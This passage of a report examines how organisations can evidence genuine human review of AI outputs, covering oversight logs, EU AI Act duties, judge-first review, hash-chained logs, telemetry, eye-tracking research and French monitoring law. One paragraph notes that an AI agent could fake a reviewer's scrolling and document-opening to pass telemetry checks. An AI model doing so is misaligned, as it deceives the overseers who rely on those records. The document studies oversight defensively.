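All four laws are worded in terms of individual decisions, but organisations will mostly have to rely on their general procedures. One reason is that a California business must tell people about a covered tool no later than when it collects the information the tool will process. The business must therefore predict, before its reviewers have seen any outputs, whether they will analyse each one properly. If they later start accepting outputs without proper analysis, the tool becomes covered and the business will have failed to give the required notice.

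A general procedure is still useful evidence if someone has checked how often staff follow it. Suppose an auditor picks 100 hiring decisions at random and finds that 96 have dated interview notes written before the manager saw the score. That is good reason to think the manager also interviewed a candidate whose notes have since been lost. If only 40 have such notes, the procedure is very weak evidence. Uber gave the court a procedure but no such figure, so the judges could not tell how often its investigators had done more than agree with the software.

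## Oversight logs: what to record and what it can prove

An oversight log could have shown the Amsterdam court what Uber's investigators did with each driver's file. Software writes the log while people work, but the log can include only events that the software can detect.

### One reviewed claim

Suppose an insurer's AI system recommends refusing a claim for storm damage because the customer missed a payment and the policy lapsed on 1 March. A reviewer accepts the recommendation, and a colleague later reverses the refusal. The log contains six entries:

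| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00: the system creates the recommendation | What the system recommended, and from which files | Whether anyone saw it |
| 14:10:05: the software displays it to the reviewer | When the reviewer could first have read it | Whether the reviewer looked at it |
| 14:10:30: the reviewer opens the payment history | Somebody using the reviewer's account opened that file | Whether they read it, and which part |
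| 14:13:10: the reviewer accepts | Somebody using the account agreed 3 minutes and 5 seconds after the display | Whether they thought about it first |
| 14:13:40: the reviewer types "Payment missed, policy lapsed" | The reason given at the time | Whether it came from the file or from the recommendation |
| Three weeks later: a colleague reverses the refusal | A second person thought the refusal was wrong | Whether the reviewer could have known |

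The entries are more informative together. Suppose the colleague found a payment dated 27 February in the payment history. If the history already listed it at 14:10, the reviewer missed it despite having the history open for up to 2 minutes and 40 seconds. If the bank reported the payment a week late, the reversal is no evidence against the reviewer. An auditor can tell which happened only if the log identifies which version of the file the reviewer opened.

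*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running AI agents in which the record of a human decision contains the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. The information presented is probably the hardest to store, because it includes everything on the screen.

The log also needs to record when the output appeared. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment on medical emergencies in which the software was set to show its recommendation partway through each case. In 103 of 306 decisions where the recommendation would have been correct, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. A log that recorded only that each case came with a recommendation would have made all 103 look like human decisions about an AI output.

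Outputs that nobody reviews belong in the log too. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people share with AI agents, gives an example of a rule for routing routine outputs. Outputs go to full review if the system's confidence is below 0.70, to a spot check if it is at least 0.70 but below 0.85, and otherwise skip review or go into a sample. An organisation with such a rule could have a perfect log of its reviews even if nobody had seen most of the outputs.

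### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
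- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12's logging requirements concern the system. They do not require the log to include which documents a reviewer opened, how long the review took, why the reviewer agreed, or whether the reviewer formed their own view.

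Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for someone who challenges a decision later. In *Bock*, the judge ruled in 2014 on a four-second record from October 2011.

The Act's rules on human oversight mostly concern the opportunity to oversee. In the European Commission's text, *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

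*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, warns deployers that an organisational chart is not enough. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Only the last item would include anything a reviewer did.

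The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. Those logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that produced a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last field exists because Article 14 forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A recital to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

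Two names in a log do not prove that two people checked a match independently. Suppose each verifier working alone misses 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same false match only 1% of the time. If the second verifier sees the first one's answer and copies it, both miss it 10% of the time, but the log contains the same two names. Better evidence would be a record of each person's answer and when they gave it, from software that hid the first answer from the second person.

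Official guidance recommends logging somewhat more than the Act requires. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, gives the example of a system that helps decide promotions. The system's log would include who performed each action, the assessors' comments, and the justification for each decision. But the guide's section on human oversight is about detecting serious incidents in the system, which do not necessarily include a reviewer's inattention.

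Automated compliance checks also fail to show whether anyone considered an AI system's output. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks organisations' answers to compliance questionnaires for failures to meet the Act. In a test on 41 answers about nine AI systems, the tool identified every log-retention problem correctly, since it only had to compare a stated period with six months. Its five categories of oversight failure cover missing measures, poor interfaces, inability to override, lack of notifications and poorly informed staff, so an organisation could avoid all five without anyone considering an output.

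None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

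### Proposals that record more about the reviewer

CHAP records much more than the Act requires. When a reviewer changes an AI draft, CHAP stores the original, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer's name and reason, the relevant policies and the time. Declining to decide or passing the case to someone else creates a separate entry, so nobody can mistake the lack of a decision for a judgement.

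Another field records whether the reviewer only improved the wording of the draft's decision or replaced the decision itself. An auditor should still read the changes, as an example from Shahid and colleagues illustrates. A reviewer softens the tone of a reply about a damaged order and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The entry classifies this as the same decision, although requesting the credit is arguably a new one.

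An unchanged approval leaves much less to examine. In *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a framework for assessing work done with AI, the reviewer justifies each score and gives the location of the evidence. A similar field in the oversight log would help. In the insurance case, the entry might read "payment history, page 2: nothing received after January". A colleague could check that in seconds and would find the February payment that contradicts it. A reviewer can still ask an AI system for the page number, but a wrong one is easy to catch.

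The log should also connect the approval to what happened next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval may record only a click that could not have changed the outcome. It recommends following an action from approval to its effects, to check that a rejection blocks it and that any later change needs a new approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit, partly because the software did not reliably link the command it ran to the proposal a person had reviewed.

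Other log fields describe a reviewer's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long items wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long each review takes, and how often the reviewer overrides or escalates. A reviewer who approves sixty items an hour has at most a minute for each on average, whatever the individual log entries contain.

There is little evidence yet that these designs can distinguish genuine from nominal review. CHAP has two software implementations that support all 39 of its operations and pass the same tests, which shows that different programs can exchange and store the same records. In the wider literature, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms mostly used simulated conditions.

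### Recording a judgement before showing the output

Software can create something like the *Anderson* memorandum for every case by hiding the AI's output until the reviewer has entered an answer. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a tool for evaluating documents that works this way:

1. The reviewer completes their own evaluation.
2. The software displays the AI's evaluation beside it and highlights the differences.
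3. For each criterion, it gives the AI's reasons and the passages they rely on.
4. The reviewer comments on the AI's evaluation and flags mistakes, and the software logs this feedback.

They demonstrated the tool on one simulated peer review, which was not a test of whether it helps reviewers.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, offers a statistical reason for this order. The share of cases in which the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it is:

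errors that get through = AI's error rate × reviewer's miss rate + covariance

The two rates are averages over all cases. The covariance is positive if the AI and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases, and zero if their failures are unrelated. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the AI's output before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

Having the reviewer judge first removes that influence, but some cases are hard for both the reviewer and the AI. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The AI errs in 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, and a reviewer who judges first would miss 10% of its errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. The average rates are 10% for the AI's errors and 30% for the reviewer's misses, so if the failures were unrelated, 3% of cases would contain a missed error. The actual figure is 4.6%, because both fail more often on hard cases.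 Agreement between the reviewer and the AI is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between unrelated sources would be, though it can still be good evidence that the reviewer formed a view.

### What agreement or a change of mind shows

| First answer | Final answer | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | Unchanged | The reviewer reached the answer without the AI | The reviewer entered the most common answer without looking |
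| Different | Unchanged | The reviewer did not follow the AI | The reviewer ignored the AI's reasons |
| Different | Changed to the AI's | The output affected the decision | The reviewer gave in, or found that the AI was right |

Overall agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the AI recommends approval in 90 of 100 cases. A careless reviewer who enters "approve" every time agrees with it in 90. A careful reviewer might agree in 92, with 85 approvals and seven refusals. The totals are almost the same, but the careless reviewer independently reached none of the AI's ten refusals. An auditor should therefore look at agreement on the rarer answer.

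To interpret a reviewer's change of mind, the auditor needs to know what the reviewer did between their first and second answers. A reviewer who switches four seconds after seeing the AI's answer, without opening anything, probably deferred to it. A reviewer who first opens the payment history the AI cited, then names the entry that changed their mind, probably considered the AI's answer.

*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, found that people who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion at all when they saw the summary. An overseer who makes a judgment before seeing an AI's output may likewise barely look at it, so never changing that judgment is not necessarily a sign of greater independence.

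Logging changes of mind may also discourage them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on whether people use AI advice less when they worry about how others see them. Participants answered a question about an image and could revise their answer if the AI disagreed. Those given reason to worry about how they looked followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often and performed worse, because they kept their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time, over advice they knew to be 85% accurate. Reviewers who expect managers to count their changes of mind could make the same mistake, and the log would make their decisions look independent.

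### Time costs and careless first answers

*World of ScoreCraft* (2025) estimates that seeing recommendations cuts the time a technologist takes to classify the stages of sleep in one overnight recording from two hours to about 103 minutes. The study did not test hiding the recommendations until the technologist had finished, but a clinic that hid them would probably lose those 17 minutes and need extra time to compare the technologist's classifications with the recommendations.

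Asking reviewers to form a view before seeing the output adds much more work when checking an output is quicker than producing one. Suppose checking a visible output takes five minutes, while forming a view first and then comparing takes 20. Judging first in every case would quadruple the work. Doing so in a random 10% of cases would raise the average from 5 minutes to 6.5. However, reviewers can tell which cases are in the sample, because the output is missing, and may take more care over them.

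If the software hides the AI's answer until the reviewer enters a first answer, a reviewer in a hurry may type anything. Signs of this include first answers entered before the reviewer has opened any document and first answers that don't vary with the case. The time taken to enter a first answer is a less reliable sign. In the experiment on image concerns, participants took 14 seconds on average, and each extra 10 seconds was associated with accuracy 2.2 percentage points lower, perhaps because people slow down when they are unsure.

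Even careful first answers may not improve final decisions. In the heart-sound study, the physicians who judged first did worse than the others when the AI was always wrong.

### When the log itself is wrong

Idle time is the most familiar problem, and correcting for it requires arbitrary choices. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of people checking AI-generated product adverts, counted any gap of more than 15 minutes between answers as a break and dropped it. When timing whole reviews, it also dropped any longer than four hours. The 15-minute rule would count a 14-minute phone call as reviewing but exclude 16 minutes of careful reading. The study could not time the first question because its record started with the first answer. In one part of the study, that answer also pre-filled a later question, so the later question appeared to take almost no time. An organisation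 should keep the raw times, so that others can apply a different rule, and mark any answer the software filled in.

Printed copies cause the opposite error. A reviewer who works from paper, like the minister in *Po'oi*, can read a document thoroughly without opening it on screen. Logging print jobs helps a little, but someone else may have printed the document.

If two colleagues share a login, nobody can tell whose judgement its log entries describe. A person with two logins can single-handedly satisfy the two-person rule for biometric matches. CHAP can require reviewers to prove their identity again before sensitive approvals, which makes sharing less convenient, but a colleague can still use a screen left unlocked.

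Clock errors matter most when reviews are short. If a server records that it displayed an output at 10:00:00, and the reviewer decides 45 seconds later on a laptop whose clock is 40 seconds slow, the log will show a five-second review. A 40-second error would hardly matter for a minister with 100 minutes, but it is ten times the four seconds recorded for Gulko. CHAP requires that the times on each participant's entries never run backwards, which catches some faults but not a clock that is consistently slow. Taking both times from the same clock avoids the problem.

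Missing entries are harder to interpret, because either the event did not happen or the software failed to record it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of genuine reviewers and 20% of nominal ones open the payment history. With perfect logging, a missing entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.80 and lowers a 50% chance of genuine review to about 6%. If the software misses 40% of openings, the ratio is 0.43 / 0.88, and the chance falls only to about 33%. An organisation that wants to rely on missing entries therefore has to test how often its logging fails. CHAP reduces one kind of gap by saving each change in a task's status together with its log entry, so that neither can exist without the other.

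### Tamper-evident storage

People can also change a log afterwards. An insurer facing a complaint might replace "Payment missed, policy lapsed" with a more thoughtful reason. CHAP uses hashes to make such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters the reason, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry.

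Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. CHAP therefore also lets reviewers sign their entries with a digital key, so the log's operator cannot forge their signatures, and lets an outside service hold a copy of the latest hash. The log stores only the hashes of sensitive documents. The insurer must keep the documents themselves for as long as the log, because a hash can confirm that a file is the one the reviewer opened, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

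These protections apply only after someone makes an entry, so they cannot show whether the reviewer paid attention beforehand. A reviewer who clicks "accept" without reading creates a valid signature and an unbroken chain of hashes, just as one who studied the file for an hour does. The likelihood ratio of the approval is therefore the same as it would be in an ordinary database. Shahid and colleagues list "a human who approves without reading the artefact" among the things that CHAP cannot defend against. It also cannot defend against a false statement that a reviewer enters at the time, such as an exaggerated review time, which secure storage would preserve exactly as entered.

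Tamper-evident storage is more useful when the order of events matters. If the log records a reviewer's signed first answer before the entry showing that the AI's output was displayed, the insurer cannot later add or alter that answer undetected. An auditor can then rule out that the reviewer copied the answer from that display, but the reviewer could still have got it from another AI system.

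## Interaction telemetry: recording what the reviewer did on screen

According to the log in the insurance example, the reviewer had the payment history open for up to 2 minutes and 40 seconds but missed a payment dated 27 February. The log doesn't show whether the line with the payment appeared on the reviewer's screen, or whether the reviewer looked at it. Interaction telemetry can help answer these questions by recording scrolling, cursor movement, keystrokes or even eye movements. More detailed records give better evidence of what the reviewer took in, but they are more intrusive.

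### From time on screen to eye movements

The simplest signal is how long a document was in the active window, the one the reviewer was working in. This is better than how long the file was open, because it excludes time the file spent behind another window. It still includes time the reviewer spends on the phone, so some programs stop the clock when nobody touches the keyboard or mouse. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025), a law firm's note on a French case, describes software that registered inactivity after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use. A slow reader, at 175 words a minute, needs almost three and a half minutes for two 300-word pages displayed side by side, so software with a three-minute limit would count that person as inactive while they were still reading.

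Scroll coverage is the share of a document that appeared in the window. Suppose the payment history fills four screens and the February payment is on the third. A reviewer who never scrolled past the second screen cannot have read that entry on screen, though they may have seen it somewhere else, perhaps on paper. High coverage doesn't show that the reviewer read the document, because dragging the scroll bar to the bottom displays all of it in about a second. The software therefore also needs to record how long each part stayed visible. If the third screen was visible for half a second, the reviewer almost certainly didn't read the February entry, but they could have read it in 40 seconds.

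Low coverage can also have a legitimate explanation. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune that Utah police sometimes submit as many as 70 affidavits about one crime scene, with only a sentence or two added or changed. He skips to the new information, so his coverage of the seventieth affidavit would be very low even though he already knew what the rest of it said.

An oversight log may already show which documents a reviewer opened, and telemetry adds how the reviewer moved between them. A reviewer who switches several times between the AI's recommendation and the payment history was probably comparing the two, while one who opens and closes six attachments in ten seconds was not reading them. But a reviewer with two monitors can compare documents without switching, so a lack of switching is only weak evidence that the reviewer didn't compare them.

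Software can also record the cursor's position several times a second, along with clicks and keystrokes. Some people move the cursor along the line they are reading and others leave it in a corner, so movement alone shows little more than that someone was there. Actions that involve the content are more informative. A reviewer who searches the payment history for "February" presumably wanted to know what happened that month. Keystrokes can show whether the reviewer typed the reasons for a decision or pasted them in, but the reviewer may have pasted from their own notes or retyped a chatbot's words.

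Gaze is the most detailed of these signals. According to the Radiological Society of North America, one recent mammography study used a small eye tracker in front of the screen, with two infrared lights and a camera. The camera captures the lights' reflections in the eyes, and software uses them to calculate where on the screen the person is looking. Researchers then identify fixations, the short pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. A fixation on the February entry would be good evidence that the reviewer's eyes reached it.

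Some of this telemetry can be collected without a computer screen. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy* describes a system that records which part of a glass slide a pathologist has in view through the eyepieces, at what magnification and for how long. It does not record where the pathologist looks within that view, so it is closer to scroll coverage than to eye tracking.

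### Things people looked at and still missed

Researchers have tracked the eyes of people reading medical images since the 1960s, partly to find out why they miss things. In an early experiment described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine studied radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules, small lumps in the lung that can be cancer. They divided the errors into three types:

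- In about 30%, the radiologist never fixated on the nodule (a search error).
- In about 25%, the radiologist looked at or very near the nodule, but for less than 600 milliseconds (a recognition error).
- In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer than that and still did not identify it (a decision error).

In about 70% of the errors, a gaze record would have shown the radiologist looking at the thing they failed to report. Gaze data can be used to warn people about areas they have not looked at, but *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that not looking is only one reason for a miss.

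The proportions depend heavily on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* summarises research in which search errors were almost non-existent when people watched a simulated flight through the colon, while errors in finding tiny calcium deposits in three-dimensional breast images were split evenly between search and recognition. In one study of searches with several targets, people had looked directly at about 90% of the targets they missed, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. According to the same review, a single cut-off such as 600 milliseconds probably cannot separate failures of recognition from failures of judgement, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. An auditor who set a fixed minimum gaze time for each line of a document would have the same problem.

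*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

These radiologists were searching in earnest, but for small bright nodules, and the gorilla was large and dark. Likewise, an insurance reviewer who opens the payment history only to confirm that the March payment is missing could look straight at the February entry without taking in what it means. A fixation on a crucial line is therefore only weak evidence that the reviewer considered it, although the absence of one is fairly strong evidence that the review was incomplete.

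### Viewing habits and correct answers

If careful reviewers leave a recognisable pattern, that pattern should predict who gets the answer right. *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images* reports a test of this by Ghezloo and colleagues. Thirty-two pathologists gave 1,073 readings of 180 skin biopsy cases in a web-based viewer, which recorded what part of the image was on screen, at what zoom level and when. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched an expert panel's, and adjusted for each pathologist's experience and training.

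Correct diagnoses were more likely with longer total viewing time (odds ratio 1.33), a larger share of time on the region the experts considered important (1.35), and more variation in zoom (1.37). Repeatedly zooming further in was associated with incorrect diagnoses (odds ratio 0.76 for a correct diagnosis).

These associations are real but small. With an odds ratio of 1.33, one step up on the study's scale of viewing time would raise a 50% chance of a correct diagnosis to about 57%. The associations may help in training pathologists, but they would be weak evidence that a pathologist was careless with a particular slide. Time on the important region is the most useful of the three measures for an auditor, but it can only be measured if an expert has already marked that region.

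Longer viewing does not always go with better answers. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, a review, concludes that correct decisions generally involve less total viewing time. An expert recognises an obvious case quickly, but in a difficult case the person who keeps looking may find what others miss. In *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, a pilot study of seven pathologists, the less expert ones kept returning to eye-catching but irrelevant parts of the image. This pattern distinguished novices from experts but had limited value in predicting which diagnoses would be wrong.

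Code review is closer to checking a written AI output, because the reviewer has to follow an argument through a text. In a 2006 experiment, Uwano and colleagues tracked the eye movements of five people looking for defects in six programs. Reviewers who spent too little time on a first scan of the whole program tended to take longer to find the defect. This is a reason to look at reading order as well as total time, but thirty reviews by five people are too few to support a rule for judging individuals.

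### Reading with an AI system's help

Two recent studies tracked the eyes of specialists reading mammograms with and without AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues used a mix of examinations with and without cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues chose cases so that the AI would often be wrong.

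| | Gommers and colleagues | Taib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 12 breast-screening radiologists | 10 readers from the NHS screening programme |
| Examinations | 150, half of them with cancer | 60, of which the AI got 28 wrong |
| Gaze with AI | Coverage of the breast fell from 11.1% to 9.5%; time on the suspicious area rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | On cancers the AI missed, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 a second |
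| Performance with AI | Overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | On the same cancers, the share that readers caught fell from a median of 71% to 39% |

With AI support, the radiologists studied by Gommers and colleagues looked at less of each breast but performed better, because they spent more of their time on the areas that mattered. Total reading time barely changed, at about 30 seconds. An employer who measured diligence by gaze coverage would have concluded that the AI was making them careless.

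In the study by Taib and colleagues, using the AI nearly halved the share of AI-missed cancers that readers caught, while their rate of fixations fell by only about 6%. That drop in fixations is statistically detectable across ten readers and many images, but it is too small to identify a single over-reliant reading. Everyone read the cases without AI first and with AI six weeks later, so anything else that changed between the two rounds could have contributed to the results.

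The preliminary study *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* found no significant change in how long or how often dentists fixated when they turned the AI on. If gaze looks the same with and without AI, it can't be used to tell whether a dentist relied on the AI.

None of these studies validates gaze, viewing time or zooming as a test of whether someone considered an AI system's output. They measured accuracy among people who were trying to do the task, so they include no reviews in name only to compare with genuine ones. A proper validation would have the same people review some outputs carefully and approve others without reading them, while trying to look diligent. Auditors would then have to tell the two apart using only the telemetry, for reviewers and documents they had not seen before.

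Such a test would also have to allow for sensible shortcuts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study recorded participants' opinions of these strategies, not how many errors each one caught, but a coverage score would clearly be higher for checking every answer, the strategy they disliked.

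### How people respond to being measured

Reviewers who know what the software records can generate that activity without reviewing anything. They can leave a document open until a timer runs out, or scroll to the bottom to activate the "approve" button. They have a financial reason to do this if telemetry affects their pay. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) reports that employees at the French property firm whose software registered inactivity could lose salary for inactive periods unless they justified them or made up the time. This gave employees a reason to keep moving the mouse while they were thinking.

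Cheap devices and programs called mouse jigglers simulate mouse movement automatically. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. An AI agent that can operate a web browser could imitate a reviewer much better by opening the relevant documents in a sensible order, scrolling at a normal reading speed and pausing over the difficult passages.

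Scrolling records can become much weaker evidence of genuine review once reviewers know that the software keeps them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of genuine reviewers scroll through a whole document at a normal reading speed, and that 10% of nominal reviewers do so when they don't know they are being recorded. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a 50% chance of genuine review to 89%. If the employer then announces that it will check scrolling, and the share of nominal reviewers who scroll this way rises to 60% while genuine reviewers behave as before, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the chance rises only to 57%.

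An employer might detect faked activity because a simple mouse jiggler moves the cursor in suspiciously regular ways, but a program can add random variation. Accusations based on such detection will also often be wrong if faking is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reviewers fake their activity, and a detector catches 95% of fakers but also flags 2% of honest reviewers. It will flag about 9 or 10 fakers and about 20 honest people.

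Another design hides most of the document and displays each passage only when the reviewer clicks on it. This gives a more reliable record of what was visible and when, and makes idle scrolling useless. But reviewers can still click through without reading, and honest reviewers work more slowly, especially when they need to compare two distant passages. The design might be worthwhile for a short document with a few crucial facts, but hardly for a 400-page file.

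Asking the reviewer to mark the passage that supports the decision is much like asking for a page reference in an oversight log. Someone else can check the passage, but an AI tool may have found it rather than the reviewer.

The most promising approach may be to give reviewers little reason to fake the telemetry, by using it to find confusing screens and impossible workloads and never to rate individuals. That restriction is hard to keep if the organisation also wants to use the records in court to defend a challenged decision. Reviewers will reasonably expect that the same records could be used to blame them.

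### What French law allows employers to record

The leading case on this kind of monitoring concerns warehouse workers. Amazon's French logistics company gave them handheld scanners, which recorded each item they stored or packed. In December 2023 France's data-protection regulator fined the company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) sets out its objections to three indicators:

- one that flagged an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one;
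- one that flagged ten minutes or more without a scan;
- one that flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The regulator accepted that Amazon needed precise information to run its warehouses, but thought these indicators monitored people too closely and could force them to justify every pause. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and statistics for 31 days.

Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed much of the decision. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on judgments of Europe's administrative courts, reports that the court found the indicators lawful because they did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required or interfere too much with workers' rights. The court upheld the objection to keeping them all for 31 days for various purposes, and reduced the fine to €15 million.

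The court's reasons, reported in PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, are useful for designing reviewer telemetry. The 1.25-second indicator existed to find mistakes and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. The ten-minute indicator ignored shorter pauses, and the third covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. By analogy, an employer in France has a fairly good argument for flagging approvals made within four seconds of an output appearing, so that somebody can check those outputs, and a weaker one for recording every pause to rank its reviewers.

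The property firm had a much weaker case than Amazon. Its software took regular screenshots and tracked which websites and programs employees used while they worked from home. In December 2024 CNIL fined it €40,000, partly because the firm had no legal basis for this monitoring and had not assessed the risks to employees. Several people also shared one administrator login to the monitoring data, so nobody could trace who had looked at it. The later Amazon appeal judgment gives little support to this kind of monitoring, because it does not concern screenshots or loss of pay.

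The ruling on retention conflicts with the needs of people who challenge decisions, because they may not ask for the evidence until months or years later. Amazon lost on this point because it could not explain why it needed every indicator for 31 days. An organisation could delete the raw telemetry within days and attach a short summary to each decision, such as how long each page of the file was visible. This is far less intrusive, but nobody could later check whether the software calculated the summary correctly. Keeping the raw data for a small random sample of decisions would allow some checking.

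Arthur Cox notes that the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act include AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An employer that used AI to judge from telemetry whether its reviewers were paying attention could therefore need a person to oversee that system too.

### Why some monitoring is worth having

Bock could prove that a lawyer had his file open for only four seconds because the law firm's own computers recorded it. The people affected by a decision cannot watch the reviewer work, so if the organisation keeps no record, they have to rely on its description of its procedures, as the Uber drivers did at first.

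Telemetry can also protect careful reviewers, such as the caseworker who read the whole file before accepting the recommendation. A record that each page stayed on screen long enough to read would be evidence against a claim that nobody opened the file, though it would not prove that the caseworker considered it. If telemetry shows that a whole team stops scrolling halfway through every file on busy afternoons, the likely cause is the workload, which managers can fix.

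However, monitoring can damage the work it is meant to measure. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) warn that poor working conditions may erode reviewers' motivation and attention. They also describe human oversight as a target for attackers, who may use bribery, coercion or hacking. Detailed telemetry could help these attackers by showing which reviewers approve outputs without looking, and at what time of day.

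For most purposes, it seems enough to record how long each document was visible and which parts the reviewer never displayed. In the worst cases, these coarse signals can show that no proper review took place, and they reveal little else about the reviewer. Gaze tracking adds a camera pointed at the reviewer's face and, judging by the evidence from radiology, an auditor can learn little from it about whether the reviewer understood what they saw. It is better suited to research with volunteers than to routine checks on employees.

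A manager who wants quick decisions, as one former Cigna doctor said her bosses did, could use telemetry to find and discourage the most careful reviewers. Giving an auditor outside the reviewers' line of management access to the records would reduce that risk.

### Judges and the Utah proposal

Courts are reluctant to let anyone examine how a judge reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the US Secretary of Agriculture about how he set the fees at a stockyard, including how thoroughly he had studied the record. The Supreme Court held that they should never have asked him such questions, and compared him to a judge, who "cannot be subjected to such a scrutiny". In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court accepted that questioning officials might sometimes be necessary, for example when they had made no formal findings that explained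 their decision.

There are good reasons for this reluctance. Judges need to be able to try out an argument and abandon it, and a losing party with access to telemetry would complain that the judge spent only 40 seconds on its best point. But the objection is much stronger against gaze records or drafts, which may reveal the arguments that tempted the judge, than against a record of whether the judge opened the file, which shows only whether the judge had an opportunity to consider them.

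In Utah, timestamps revealed that judges had approved hundreds of search warrants in less than 30 seconds each. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, the think tank Libertas Institute and the state's association of criminal defence lawyers then proposed requiring judges to highlight, copy or write down the part of the application that established probable cause. State representative Brian King agreed to sponsor the bill, though nobody had drafted it when the article was published.

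The courts objected that review time was the wrong thing to measure. Michael Drechsel, an assistant state court administrator, argued that the question was whether judges were approving warrants without probable cause, and that the courts had seen no sign of this. Shaughnessy called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". He pointed out that an officer may have already discussed the case with the judge by telephone, and that simple warrants for blood tests, which made up about a third of the approvals under 30 seconds, can be read that quickly.

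Steven Burton, of the defence lawyers' association, replied that a judge who approves a sound application without reading it carefully is right only by chance. Burton was concerned with whether the review occurred, while Drechsel was concerned with whether it was effective.

Drechsel's argument depends on somebody discovering the mistakes. A defendant can ask a court to rule that a warrant lacked probable cause, but court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune in 2018 that such challenges were rare. Several judges had never seen one, and Judge James Blanch had seen two in six years. Challenges may be rare because the warrants were good, or because a defence lawyer has to ask one judge to find that another was wrong. With so few challenges, the lack of known errors is weak evidence that judges were reading the applications.

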